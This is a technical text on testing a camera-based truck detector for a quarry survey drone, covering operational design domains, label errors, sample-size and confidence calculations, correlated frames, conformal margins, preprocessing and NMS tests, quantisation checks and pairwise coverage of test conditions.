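The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the detector is meant to work. EASA, in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system. The system's domain covers matters such as altitude and weather. The detector's ODD refines these and adds properties of the camera image, such as brightness, contrast and blur. The drone's ODD might look like this:

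| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Height above ground | 40 to 120 metres |
| Camera angle | Within 5° of straight down |
| Sun | At least 15° above the horizon |
| Weather | Dry, without fog |
| Ground | Gravel, sand or asphalt, without snow |
| Average image brightness | 60 to 200 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| Motion blur | At most 2 pixels |

Real examples have the same form. Cima and colleagues limit their aircraft detector to the period from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, with the aircraft pitched by no more than 30° and rolled by no more than 60°. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a pedestrian system with a deliberately minimal ODD of single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. A narrow ODD makes the safety argument easier to complete, but it limits what the product can do. For example, this drone is not permitted to operate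 at night, even though the quarry does.

EASA notes that parameter ranges can depend on each other. For example, the drone might fly at 120 metres in clear air but only at 80 metres in haze. EASA also wants experts on the system and on the learned component to review the parameters, because testers won't collect images for a parameter that was left out. If the parameters omit wet ground, nobody will check whether the detector mistakes puddles for trucks.

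Recall depends on how often each condition occurs, so a list of ranges is not enough to define it. Pai defines the failure probability of a network as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose 95% of the trucks the drone encounters are in full daylight, where recall is 0.995, and 5% are in low sun, where recall is 0.90. The overall recall is 0.95 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.990. The detector meets its requirement but misses one truck in ten in low sun. If the quarry moves its flights to the late afternoon, the detector no longer meets the requirement.

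Cima and colleagues warn that averages can hide weak regions like this. One remedy is to require a minimum recall in each important condition. This multiplies the number of test images needed, and choosing the conditions is itself a test-design problem.

### Errors in the ground truth

Testers judge a detector's output against the labels on the test images, and these labels contain errors. Cima and colleagues note that people who label the same image are likely to give slightly different answers each time. The requirements should therefore cover the labels too. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* has three such requirements: each box must include the entire pedestrian, it must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so, and every pedestrian must have a correct label.

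Label errors within the 10% allowance can still affect the score. If a label is 10% too wide and 10% too tall, a perfect detector's box has an IoU of 1/(1.1 × 1.1), or 0.83, with it. The box passes at an IoU limit of 0.5 but fails at 0.85, so a score at strict limits partly measures how accurately the annotators drew the boxes. On a truck of 20 by 10 pixels, these errors are only 2 pixels in width and 1 in height.

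Wrong labels also limit the recall a detector can score. If 2% of the "trucks" in the test set are really containers, a detector that ignores every container can score at most 0.98, so it will fail a requirement of 0.99. Testers usually notice these errors because they look at the misses.

Overlooked trucks are more dangerous because they make the detector look better. Suppose the images contain 1,000 trucks, and annotators overlook 20 that are half hidden in dust. The detector finds 975 of the 980 labelled trucks but none of the 20. Its measured recall is 0.995, but its real recall is 0.975. Checking the misses doesn't reveal the error, since nobody recorded these trucks as misses. If testers correct only the labels that count against the detector, they raise the measured recall further. To show a miss rate below 1%, they need labels that omit well under 1% of the trucks.

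More careful labelling helps, but two annotators looking at a dusty picture may both miss the same truck. A source of truth that doesn't use the picture is better. The quarry could log each truck's satellite position, which would reveal a truck hidden in dust but not the exact edges of its box. In EASA's example of a landing system, reviewers check the marked runway corners by hand, analyse the errors statistically and compare the labels with other data.

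### How many trucks a test needs

Assume for now that the labels are right and that each test truck is an independent trial, drawn from the ODD in the proportions that the drone will meet. Suppose the detector's true recall is exactly 0.99. It then finds all of n trucks with probability 0.99ⁿ. The tester wants this probability to be at most 0.05, so that a detector at or below the limit rarely passes:

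0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 trucks, and the detector must find all of them. A single miss needs a larger test to make up for it. The probability of at most one miss is 0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 473. The same method gives the other numbers in this table, all for a confidence level of 95%:

| Misses allowed | To show recall of 0.95 | To show recall of 0.99 | To show recall of 0.999 |
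|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

For any other result, the tester can use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the detector misses k of n trucks, the upper bound on its miss rate is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to i = k

The drone's detector found 96 of 100 trucks at a threshold of 0.25. With k = 4 misses in n = 100 trucks, p is 0.089, so the test shows a recall of at least 0.911. Although the measured recall is 0.96, the test doesn't show that the true recall is at least 0.95, and it is far from showing 0.99.

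The 95% confidence level means that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times with new trucks, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be correct. Any one bound is either right or wrong, and Cima and colleagues warn against reading a confidence level as the probability that the true value lies in the reported range.

A good detector can also fail. One with a true recall of 0.995, half the miss rate the requirement allows, has a 22% chance of finding all 299 trucks. Another with a recall of 0.999 still fails about one time in four. The larger test with one miss allowed passes this second detector 92% of the time, so it may be worth including 174 more trucks to reduce the risk of rejecting a good detector.

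Testers must choose between the two tests before testing begins. Suppose they plan for 299 trucks, see one miss, and then add 174 trucks in the hope of passing the larger test. A detector with a recall of exactly 0.99 would pass this combined procedure about 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%. Retraining the detector after a failure and reusing the same images is worse, because the engineers now know which images it must get right.

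False alarms have no fixed number of trials, so the calculation uses flight time. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of one per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e⁻ᵀ. After three hours this is just under 0.05, so about three hours without a false alarm show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per hour. If one false alarm occurs, showing the same thing takes 4.7 hours. These hours must cover the ground that the drone will actually see, because a detector that raises no false alarms over one patch of sand may still raise them elsewhere.

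Some formulas demand many more images because they answer a harder question. Pai wanted the measured miss rate to lie within 0.012 of the true one, with at most a 0.001 chance of a larger difference. Pai used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, n is 26,393. The inequality holds for any distribution of bounded results, so it overestimates the number of images needed for simple hits and misses. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. At a miss rate near 0.1, it would reduce n to about 6,800. Halving ε quadruples n with either method.

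### Why video frames count for less

The drone's camera can record 299 images of trucks in less than a minute, but they are not 299 independent trials. Twenty images of one truck taken within two seconds are almost the same picture, so dust that hides the truck in one image probably hides it in the next.

Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error in a sequence of images. A network may fail on one image because of an isolated quirk, and changing a single pixel may be enough to correct the result. It may also fail because the training images contained few examples of the current conditions, or because those conditions make the task harder. In either case, the errors continue from frame to frame.

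A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information the frames contain. Suppose there are n frames in passes of m frames each, and r is the correlation between the results of two frames in the same pass. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If v is the variance of a single result, the variance of the total for one pass is mv[1 + (m − 1)r], compared with mv for independent frames. The frames are therefore worth

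n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent trials. For 6,000 frames in passes of 20 with a correlation of 0.8, this is 6,000/16.2, or about 370. That is enough to show a recall of 0.99 if the detector misses nothing, but not if it misses one.

Recording at twice the frame rate would give 12,000 frames in passes of 40. Even if the correlation stayed at 0.8, these would be worth only 373 independent trials. Flying twice as many passes at the original frame rate would give 741. Testers should therefore spend money on new trucks, days and places before labelling more frames of the same scene.

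The correlation is hard to estimate when the detector makes few errors. A simpler method is to treat each pass as one trial and count it as a failure if the detector misses the truck at any moment when the planner needs the detection. The 6,000 frames come from 300 passes, just above the 299 required if no pass fails. Separate passes can be correlated too. If all 300 go over the same ten trucks, the test may reveal little about how well the detector finds other trucks.

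Correlation also affects requirements that combine several images, such as Pai's rule of six out of 12. If the network either found a sign in all 12 images or missed it in all of them, a recall of 0.9 per image would make the system fail in one taxi operation out of ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set the requirements, not to verify them. Because a network can meet the per-image requirement and still exceed the system's failure limit, the tester must also check whole sequences. Showing a failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure.

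### Failure rates too low to test

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the reliability they must show. By the rule of three, testing an airliner against its target of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 340 years, and the count would restart after any change to the software.

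Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered running several independently written programs and comparing their outputs. The combination rarely fails if the programs fail independently, but they argued that showing this independence would take the same impractical amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer started with no opinion about its reliability. Under their assumptions, the observer should expect it to run for another t hours without failing with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two. Better evidence about how engineers built the program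 can improve these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify the most extreme reliability claims.

Pai explains that existing aviation guidelines deal with this problem by relying on rigorous development for software and setting numerical failure-rate targets only for hardware. For learned components, Pai expects regulators to require both rigorous development and numerical targets.

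The usual reply to the two 1993 papers is that no single component has to be that reliable. The drone must not fly low over an unreported truck in more than one case in 100,000, so a direct test would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. With a detector that misses one truck in 100 and a rangefinder that fails once in 1,000, separate tests of 299 and 2,995 trials are enough if the two components fail independently.

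Butler and Finelli's objection applies to that condition. Suppose one pass in 1,000 goes through thick dust that blinds both the camera and the laser. The pair then fails on at least one pass in 1,000, 100 times more often than the calculation predicts. Engineers can look for such shared causes and test them directly, in this case by flying through dust, but they can only test the causes they think of.

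Two different networks give weaker protection than two different sensors. Zouzou and colleagues compared the box accuracy of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 on the same runway images and found no clear correlation. This is encouraging, but they measured how well the boxes fit, not whether both networks miss the same runway. They also trained both networks on the same images, so a condition missing from those images could cause both to fail.

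Operation can also supply some of the evidence. The drone could begin with flights over areas without people, where a missed truck harms nobody, and each pass over a truck whose position is known would count as a trial. After 2,995 independent passes without a miss, the quarry could claim a recall of 0.999 and allow flights where a miss could do more harm. This works only if the weights and the conditions stay the same. It also can't demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, for the reason Littlewood and Strigini gave. The argument is convincing for a survey drone with a second sensor, but much less so for an airliner that depends on a camera alone.

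### Adding a safety margin to each box

A detector can find every truck and still draw boxes that are slightly too small. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works out how much to enlarge the boxes by measuring the detector's errors on a separate set of labelled calibration images. It treats the detector as a fixed function, so it requires no retraining.

Zouzou and colleagues applied it to runways. Their method has four steps:

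1. Run the detector on the calibration images and match each reported box with the true one.
2. For each of the four sides, measure how far the true edge lies outside the reported edge. The number is negative if the reported box already extends beyond the true edge.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and give each side a quarter of it. Sort the n errors for each side and take the one at position (1 − α/4)(n + 1), rounded up.
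4. In operation, move each side of every reported box outwards by the error found for that side.

Suppose the drone's engineers have 99 calibration trucks and choose α = 0.2. Each side gets 0.05, and 0.95 × 100 = 95, so they take the 95th smallest error. If this is 4 pixels for the left side, they move every left edge 4 pixels to the left.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the next truck comes from the same source as the 99, its left-side error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest calibration error. The chance that at least one of the four sides fails is therefore at most 20%, and the enlarged box encloses the whole truck with a probability of at least 80%. This holds regardless of how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

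Zouzou and colleagues chose α = 0.3, which guarantees that at least 70% of boxes enclose the runway. On the test images, 73.9% to 77.1% did, depending on the network and whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the box size. The margin averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. For YOLOv5 with fixed margins, the strict score, which counts only fully enclosed runways, rose from 0.77 to 56.86, and the ordinary score fell from 96.88 to 92.67 because some boxes had become too large.

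These results agree with the theory, but a 30% error rate is far too high for a landing system that needs the whole runway in its box. A lower rate requires larger margins and more calibration images. For α = 0.01, each of the box's four sides is allowed an error rate of 0.0025, and the method needs at least 399 images. With exactly 399, each side's margin is the largest error for that side among those images, so one wrong label could determine it.

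The guarantee also doesn't cover trucks the detector misses, since there is no box to enlarge, so it doesn't replace the test of recall. It holds only on average over all trucks, so the target could be met even if large trucks were fully enclosed 95% of the time and small ones only 50%.

The method depends on one assumption, that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the images is equally probable, so nothing distinguishes the new one in advance. The assumption is weaker than independence, but real flights can easily break it. If the engineers calibrate in summer and the drone flies in low winter sun, long shadows may produce errors larger than any in the calibration set, and the 80% no longer holds. Video also breaks the assumption, because ninety-nine frames from five passes resemble one another more than they resemble a frame from a sixth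 pass. The margin may therefore be too small for the next truck, even on the same afternoon.

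## Unit tests for the code around the network and for the deployed model

A recall measured on 299 trucks applies only to the program that processed those images. If the software on the drone swaps two colour channels or rounds the weights, the drone is running a different detector. Ordinary tests can find such faults because the code that prepares images, trains the network, filters boxes and converts the weights for another chip has exact requirements. Only the step from pixels to scores has no exact requirement.

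*Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a study of 9,129 open-source deep-learning projects, found that 68% of the projects it sampled had no unit tests.

### From the camera to the network and back

Each step around the network has its own typical faults:

| Step | Typical fault | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A new library reads JPEG files differently | Slightly different scores, or missing frames | Decode stored files and compare them with saved pixel values, within 2 levels of 255 |
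| Colour order | Red and blue are swapped | Yellow trucks turn light blue, while white ones look normal | A pure red image must fill only the red channel |
| Resizing | The code keeps one pixel in four instead of averaging | More misses on small trucks and noisy images | Black and white stripes one pixel wide must become even grey when halved |
| Padding | The code stretches a wide frame into a square | Trucks have the wrong proportions | A drawn square must stay square |
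| Normalisation | The code divides by 255 twice | The image is almost black | Pixel values 0 and 255 must become 0 and 1 |
| Mapping boxes back | The code forgets the padding | Every box is off by the same distance | A box with known coordinates must come back to them |
| NMS | A deleted box can still delete others | Trucks go missing in crowded rows | Random lists of boxes |

These faults are easy to overlook because the program keeps running and still finds some trucks. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes cases from companies that put networks on phones. One published network expects colour values from −1 to 1, and another expects 0 to 1. With the wrong scale, a network receives a washed-out image and loses accuracy without an error message. The paper's remedy is to run the same image through a trusted version of the pipeline and compare the two pipelines' outputs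 after every step. If the pixel values differ, the test swaps the red and blue channels and compares again, and a match shows that they were in the wrong order.

The decoding test needs a tolerance because the JPEG standard doesn't require all decoders to produce identical pixels (*Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, 2019). *SysNoise* (2023) measured a drop in accuracy when the deployed system used a different decoder from the training system. Decoders also differ in which files they accept. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) left 276 files out of a speed comparison because at least one decoder rejected them. If the drone's decoder rejects a frame, the program must report an error rather than return an empty list of boxes, which the planner would interpret as an empty quarry.

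The resizing method matters most when images are noisy. When an image shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, the usual bilinear method calculates each new pixel from four of the 16 old ones. Area averaging uses all 16, which cancels more of the noise. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) compared the two on images with strong added noise, and YOLOv8 had an average precision of about 78% with area averaging and 29% with the bilinear method. The drone halves its images exactly, so both methods average the same four pixels, and a test written for this camera could miss a fault that appears with a different camera.

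Stretching images can do as much damage. With the same networks and ultrasound images, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) measured heads with an average error of 49.45 mm when the program stretched the images and 16.59 mm when it padded them.

Suppose the quarry buys a camera with frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels. The program halves them to 640 by 360 and adds 140 rows of grey above and below to make a square. To map a point (x, y) from the network's output back to the frame, it must calculate

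x_frame = x / 0.5 and y_frame = (y − 140) / 0.5

If the programmer forgets to subtract 140, every box is 280 pixels too low. At a height of 60 metres, each pixel covers 10 centimetres, so the box is off by 28 metres on the ground. The planner then blocks a circle of 15 metres around an empty patch of ground and leaves the truck outside it.

A convenient test maps a box into the network's coordinates and back, and checks that it returns to the same place. But if the code omits the padding in both directions, the errors cancel and the test passes. Engineers should therefore also check a few boxes whose coordinates they have worked out by hand. These boxes need different values for x and y, because a corner at (200, 200) looks the same after the two are swapped. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists swapped box coordinates among the faults that occur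 when a model moves to a new system.

### Properties that NMS must satisfy

NMS has to work on any list of boxes, so a handful of examples is a weak test. Engineers can instead write down properties that must hold for every input and let a program try thousands of random lists. Three properties come to mind easily:

1. Every box in the output is also in the input, with the same coordinates and score.
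2. No two boxes in the output have an IoU above the threshold.
3. Running NMS on its own output changes nothing.

However, a faulty program that always returns an empty list satisfies all three. The test needs a fourth property:

4. For every deleted box, the output contains a box with an equal or higher score whose IoU with the deleted one is above the threshold.

This property also catches a subtler fault, in which boxes that have already been deleted can still cause others to be deleted. Suppose three boxes of 80 by 40 pixels lie in a row, with left edges at 200, 220 and 240 and scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 60/100 = 0.6, and the outer two have an IoU of 40/120 = 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS should delete only the middle box. A program with this fault would also delete the right-hand box, and its output of one box would satisfy the first three properties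 but not the fourth.

If no two scores are equal, properties 1, 2 and 4 leave only one possible output. The box with the highest score must be kept, because there is no higher-scoring box to justify deleting it. Each remaining box, in descending order of score, must be deleted if it overlaps a kept higher-scoring box too much (property 2) and kept otherwise (property 4). These properties therefore specify NMS completely, but a correct implementation can still delete the box of a real truck parked close to another.

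The random lists must contain overlaps. If a generator places boxes of 80 by 40 pixels uniformly at random over the frame, fewer than one pair in 1,800 has an IoU above 0.5, so most lists of ten boxes would give NMS nothing to delete. A better generator places a few boxes at random and adds slightly shifted copies of them. It should also produce empty lists, equal scores and boxes with no area. Two boxes with no area have an IoU of 0/0, which many programs treat as "not a number". Checking whether this value exceeds the threshold returns false, so NMS keeps both boxes.

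The test should calculate IoU with separate code. If it uses the same function as NMS, an error in that function affects both the NMS output and the check, and the test may still pass.

Python libraries such as Hypothesis generate random inputs and reduce a failing one to a small example. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) extends Hypothesis to nested arrays. One of its tests exposed a bug in the widely used PyArrow library by writing random arrays to a file, reading them back and comparing them with the originals. The stated property can also be wrong. *PBT-Bench* (2026) describes a test for a date library where the developers had to correct the property instead of the code. Writing "at or above the threshold" in property 2 would be the same kind of mistake.

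### Tests of the training code

The best-known test of training code is to train the network on a tiny batch, such as four labelled images, for a few hundred steps. The loss should fall almost to zero, and the detector should return the labelled boxes. If either doesn't happen, a layer may not be receiving updates or the labels may be in the wrong format.

Fitting one batch misses most faults, because a network that ignores half of its input can still memorise a few images. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, planted 17 kinds of silent fault in published models and ran several test tools on them. On 191 models not used to develop the tools, fitting one batch caught 22% of the faults, while a set of 18 quick checks caught 78%. The 18 checks also reported a failure on 6% of the intact models, where the alarms were false or harmless.

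One of the 18 checks replaces the first image in a batch and verifies that the outputs for the other images stay the same. It found a bug in GCViT, a published image classifier, whose scores for one image depended on which other images were in the batch.

Gwardys also looked at 28 bugs that PyTorch users had reported on Stack Overflow. Such checks could have caught only three of them. Many of the others were in the data loading, the metrics or the training settings, which need separate tests.

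Augmentation is a common source of data faults. Training programs flip, rotate and crop images to add variety, and the labels must change with them. To test this, the engineers draw a white rectangle on a black image, label it, run the augmentation code and check that the new label encloses the white pixels. In a frame 1,280 pixels wide, a mirror flip moves a box with edges at 200 and 280 to 1,000 and 1,080. A box with edges at 600 and 680 is centered, so the test would pass even if the code never flipped the labels.

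Another test checks that the training and test images don't overlap. Comparing files byte by byte finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash also finds near-copies, because it reduces each image to a short code that changes little when the image changes slightly. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) uses a 64-bit hash and groups images whose codes differ in at most six bits from that of a central image. With a random split, 75% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set, compared with none when whole groups were assigned to one set or the other.

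Such copies inflate the score. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), a network correctly classified between 94.1% and 100% of the test images that had a near-copy in training, depending on the dataset. These were pictures of program files, but the same can happen with video. If the engineers send a random 80% of the drone's frames to training, almost every test frame will have a neighbour from the same 20-frame pass in the training set. The truck moves across the picture during a pass, so comparing hashes may miss some of the neighbours. It is safer to assign whole passes to either training or testing and check that no pass number appears in both.

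### Comparing the deployed model with the original

The trained network uses 32-bit numbers (FP32). To run it on the drone's small computer, engineers export it to another file format and often reduce the numbers to 16 bits (FP16) or to 8-bit integers (INT8). The INT8 step is called quantisation. In the simple form that Qiu and colleagues describe, it replaces a value x with

q = 255 × (x − min) / (max − min), rounded to a whole number

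The range from min to max comes from running the network on a set of calibration images. With a range of −2 to 6, the value 1.00 becomes 96, which converts back to 1.01. If one unusual calibration image raises the max to 60, the same value becomes 12, which converts back to 0.92.

A back-to-back test runs the same images through the original and the exported version and compares the results. They won't match exactly, because chips add numbers in different orders and round differently. The drone's limits might be:

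| Comparison | FP32 export | INT8 export |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any of the 8,400 scores | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Largest shift of a box edge, for scores above 0.1 | 0.1 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Trucks that only the original finds | None | 1 in 500 |

The limits should follow from the requirements. At the maximum height of 120 metres, two pixels cover 0.8 metres of ground, which is within the 3 metres the planner can tolerate. Losing one truck in 500 would reduce recall from 0.995 to 0.993, which is still above the required 0.99. The table needs separate limits for scores and for lost trucks, because a small change in score, such as from 0.26 to 0.24, can lose a truck by putting it below the drone's confidence threshold.

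Tests of a converted model should compare individual decisions as well as overall accuracy. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four common tools. None of the 34 strict FP32 conversions changed any decisions. One INT8 version of the classifier ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of its decisions on 7,854 images, but its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because it corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones. Two INT8 versions made with different calibration images disagreed on 3.44% of the images, so engineers must test the exact file that will fly.

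Rane also found a smaller test. Before any conversion, he picked the 200 images on which the original classifier's top two classes were closest. Each of the 40 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of the decisions on the full image set also changed at least one decision on these 200 images. Random sets of 200 images caught 95% of those conversions, so the gain is modest. For a detector, the equivalent would be trucks with scores near the confidence threshold, though Rane did not test detectors.

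Detectors can lose more accuracy. *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025) reports that full INT8 conversion lowered YOLOv8's average precision by about 6.5 points. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) describes a YOLOv8 detector that, after an INT8 export, still produced coordinates for all 8,400 candidates but gave every class a score of zero, so it reported no objects. Its developers did not find the cause.

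Testing each conversion step separately helps locate a fault. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) found that a satellite-image detector had already lost 3.24 points at FP16. The other models lost less than 0.4 points at that precision, so rounding was an unlikely cause. The developers attributed the loss to a single operation that gave different results on the target chip.

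Such faults are much harder to find without the original for comparison. Li and colleagues gave an AI agent the weights of faulty models and a few hundred images. In two detectors, they had flipped the filters of one layer, as a faulty converter might. This lowered average precision from 38 by 5 points in one detector and 9 in the other, but the agent declared both fault-free because the drop was within the sampling noise.

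The test has to run on the target hardware. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same INT8 classifier on several processors. Two that used the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000 images, while pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. A Qualcomm accelerator did not use the supplied quantisation ranges, and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005 without an error message. Even small rounding differences can mean that a mathematical proof about the original network does not hold for the deployed version.

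### Timing and memory

The drone's program must finish each frame before the next one arrives, which leaves 100 milliseconds at ten frames per second. The test should time the whole path from camera to boxes. In *A Unified Framework for License Plate Identification and Character-Recognition* (2026), a frame took 6.8 milliseconds on a small Nvidia computer, of which the network took only 4.7. INT8 also reduced the network's memory use from 840 to 315 megabytes.

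Using lower-precision numbers doesn't always make a network faster. Shin found that INT8 roughly doubled the network's speed on processors with a suitable instruction, but made it about 1.7 times slower on two processors without one. In another case, a missing library file made a program run on the CPU instead of the GPU without warning. Each image took 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41, and only a timing test would have revealed the problem.

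*Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) fixes the chip's clock speeds and lets the chip cool to about 50°C before each run. This makes measurements repeatable, but the drone also needs a test with the chip hot and at its normal power settings. The requirement should limit the processing time of the slowest frames, because an average can hide late ones. NMS takes longer when there are more boxes. If none overlap, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes need 499,500, so the test images should include cluttered scenes.

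Memory tests should run for as long as a flight. At about 10 frames per second, a program that fails to release half a megabyte per frame uses up a gigabyte in a little over three minutes.

### Known faults and planted faults

Studies of real faults help testers decide what to look for. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova and colleagues analysed 1,059 online posts and bug reports and interviewed 20 developers. They sorted the faults into 92 types under five headings: the model, training, tensors and inputs, use of the graphics chip, and programming interfaces. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) added 304 faults from putting models on phones.

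*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) used the 2019 taxonomy to sort faults from one public benchmark. Of 25 entries, seven concerned settings such as the learning rate, five concerned activation functions (the nonlinear functions between layers) and three concerned missing preprocessing. These proportions may not hold for detectors, since the benchmark is mostly small training programs. Such faults may also be unrealistic. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) examined five collections, and according to Gwardys, only a minority of the faults met its conditions for realism.

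Mutation testing uses planted faults to check the tests. Engineers make one small change to the program, run all the tests and see whether any fail. If none do, a test may be missing. For example, an engineer might change "above the threshold" to "at or above the threshold" in NMS code with a threshold of 0.5. Random boxes rarely have an IoU of exactly 0.5, so tests that use them would probably still pass. The engineer could then add a test with two boxes of equal height, each 60 pixels wide, with one shifted sideways by 20 pixels. They share 40 columns out of 80, so their IoU is exactly 0.5. No test can catch a change that doesn't affect the program's behavior, such as swapping the two boxes passed to the IoU function.

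Engineers can also plant faults in the training data or the weights to check whether the test images are good enough. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) traces this idea to a tool called DeepMutation. A later tool, DeepCrime, bases the faults it plants on real ones.

Suppose the engineers remove every picture of a yellow truck from the training set. The detector may then miss yellow trucks, but every test of the code and of the conversion will still pass: the images decode correctly, NMS satisfies its four properties, and the drone's copy of the network matches the original. The engineers will discover this problem only if their test images include yellow trucks.

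## Choosing test images: coverage of operating conditions and of neurons

Testers can't tell from a recall figure what was missing from the test images, such as yellow trucks, so they need to check what the images cover. They can compare the images with a list of operating conditions, or run them through the network and record which neurons activate.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose the quarry's testers choose four factors with three levels each: flying height (40, 80 or 120 metres), sun (low, medium or high), ground (gravel, sand or asphalt) and truck colour (white, yellow or dark grey). These make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Nine tests are enough to include every pair of levels:

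| Test | Height | Sun | Ground | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | low | gravel | white |
| 2 | 40 m | medium | sand | dark grey |
| 3 | 40 m | high | asphalt | yellow |
| 4 | 80 m | low | sand | yellow |
| 5 | 80 m | medium | asphalt | white |
| 6 | 80 m | high | gravel | dark grey |
| 7 | 120 m | low | asphalt | dark grey |
| 8 | 120 m | medium | gravel | yellow |
| 9 | 120 m | high | sand | white |

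For any two columns of the table, each possible pair of values appears in exactly one row. Ground and truck colour, for example, have nine possible pairs. No smaller set of tests could cover all nine, because each test covers only one of them.

The table has one test for each of the nine combinations of height and sun, and simple arithmetic gives the other two factors. If the levels of each factor are numbered 0, 1 and 2 in the order given above, with height as a and sun as b, then the ground is the remainder when a + b is divided by 3, and the colour is the remainder when a + 2b is divided by 3. In test 6, a is 1 and b is 2, so a + b is 3, which leaves 0 (gravel), and a + 2b is 5, which leaves 2 (dark grey). The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. Ten factors of three levels have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 tests can cover every pair of levels from different factors.

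Software engineers often test only pairs because nearly all failures seem to come from interactions between a few parameters, as Sekhon (2019) notes in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*. That experience comes from ordinary programs, and a detector may fail only when three conditions coincide. A yellow truck on pale sand under a high sun might be hard to see, but the table's only yellow truck on sand is in test 4, where the sun is low. The nine tests cover 36 of the four factors' 108 possible triples. Covering all 108 takes at least 27 tests.

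Some combinations may also be impossible. If a power line over the only asphalt road prevents flights at 40 metres, the testers have to drop test 3. This leaves the five other pairs in that test uncovered, such as a yellow truck under a high sun. The testers can cover them with two new tests under a high sun, one of a yellow truck on gravel from 40 metres and one of a yellow truck on asphalt from 80 metres.

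### How many trucks each test needs

The table determines which flights to make, but not how many trucks to photograph on each one. With one truck per flight, nine trucks would give full pair coverage. If the detector found all nine, this would show, at 95% confidence, only that its recall is at least 0.72.

To show a recall of 0.99 separately in each of the nine tests, the testers would need 9 × 299 = 2,691 trucks and no misses. They can use fewer trucks by pooling results across tests, because every level appears in three of them. With 100 trucks per test, or 900 in total, the set contains 300 yellow trucks, 300 trucks on sand, 300 trucks in low sun and so on. If the detector finds all 300 yellow trucks, the testers have shown a recall of 0.99 for yellow trucks, averaged over the conditions of those three tests. They haven't shown it for yellow trucks on sand, because the set contains only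 100 of those, and finding all 100 shows a recall of 0.97.

A balanced set also gives the wrong overall recall. A third of its trucks are yellow. If only 5% of the quarry's trucks are yellow and the detector often misses yellow ones, recall on the set will be lower than recall in operation. To measure overall recall, testers need to weight the results by how often each condition occurs or use a separate random sample.

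### A runway dataset built from its operating conditions

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, built a set of runway images by writing down the operational design domain (ODD) first and then generating images to fill it. The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the start of the runway. It is within 3° of the centreline, on a descent path of 1.8° to 5.2°, with its nose between 15° down and 5° up. The limits on the other two angles tighten as it gets closer:

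| Distance from the runway | Yaw (nose left or right) | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | up to 24° | up to 30° |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | up to 24° | up to 15° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | up to 18.5° | up to 10° |

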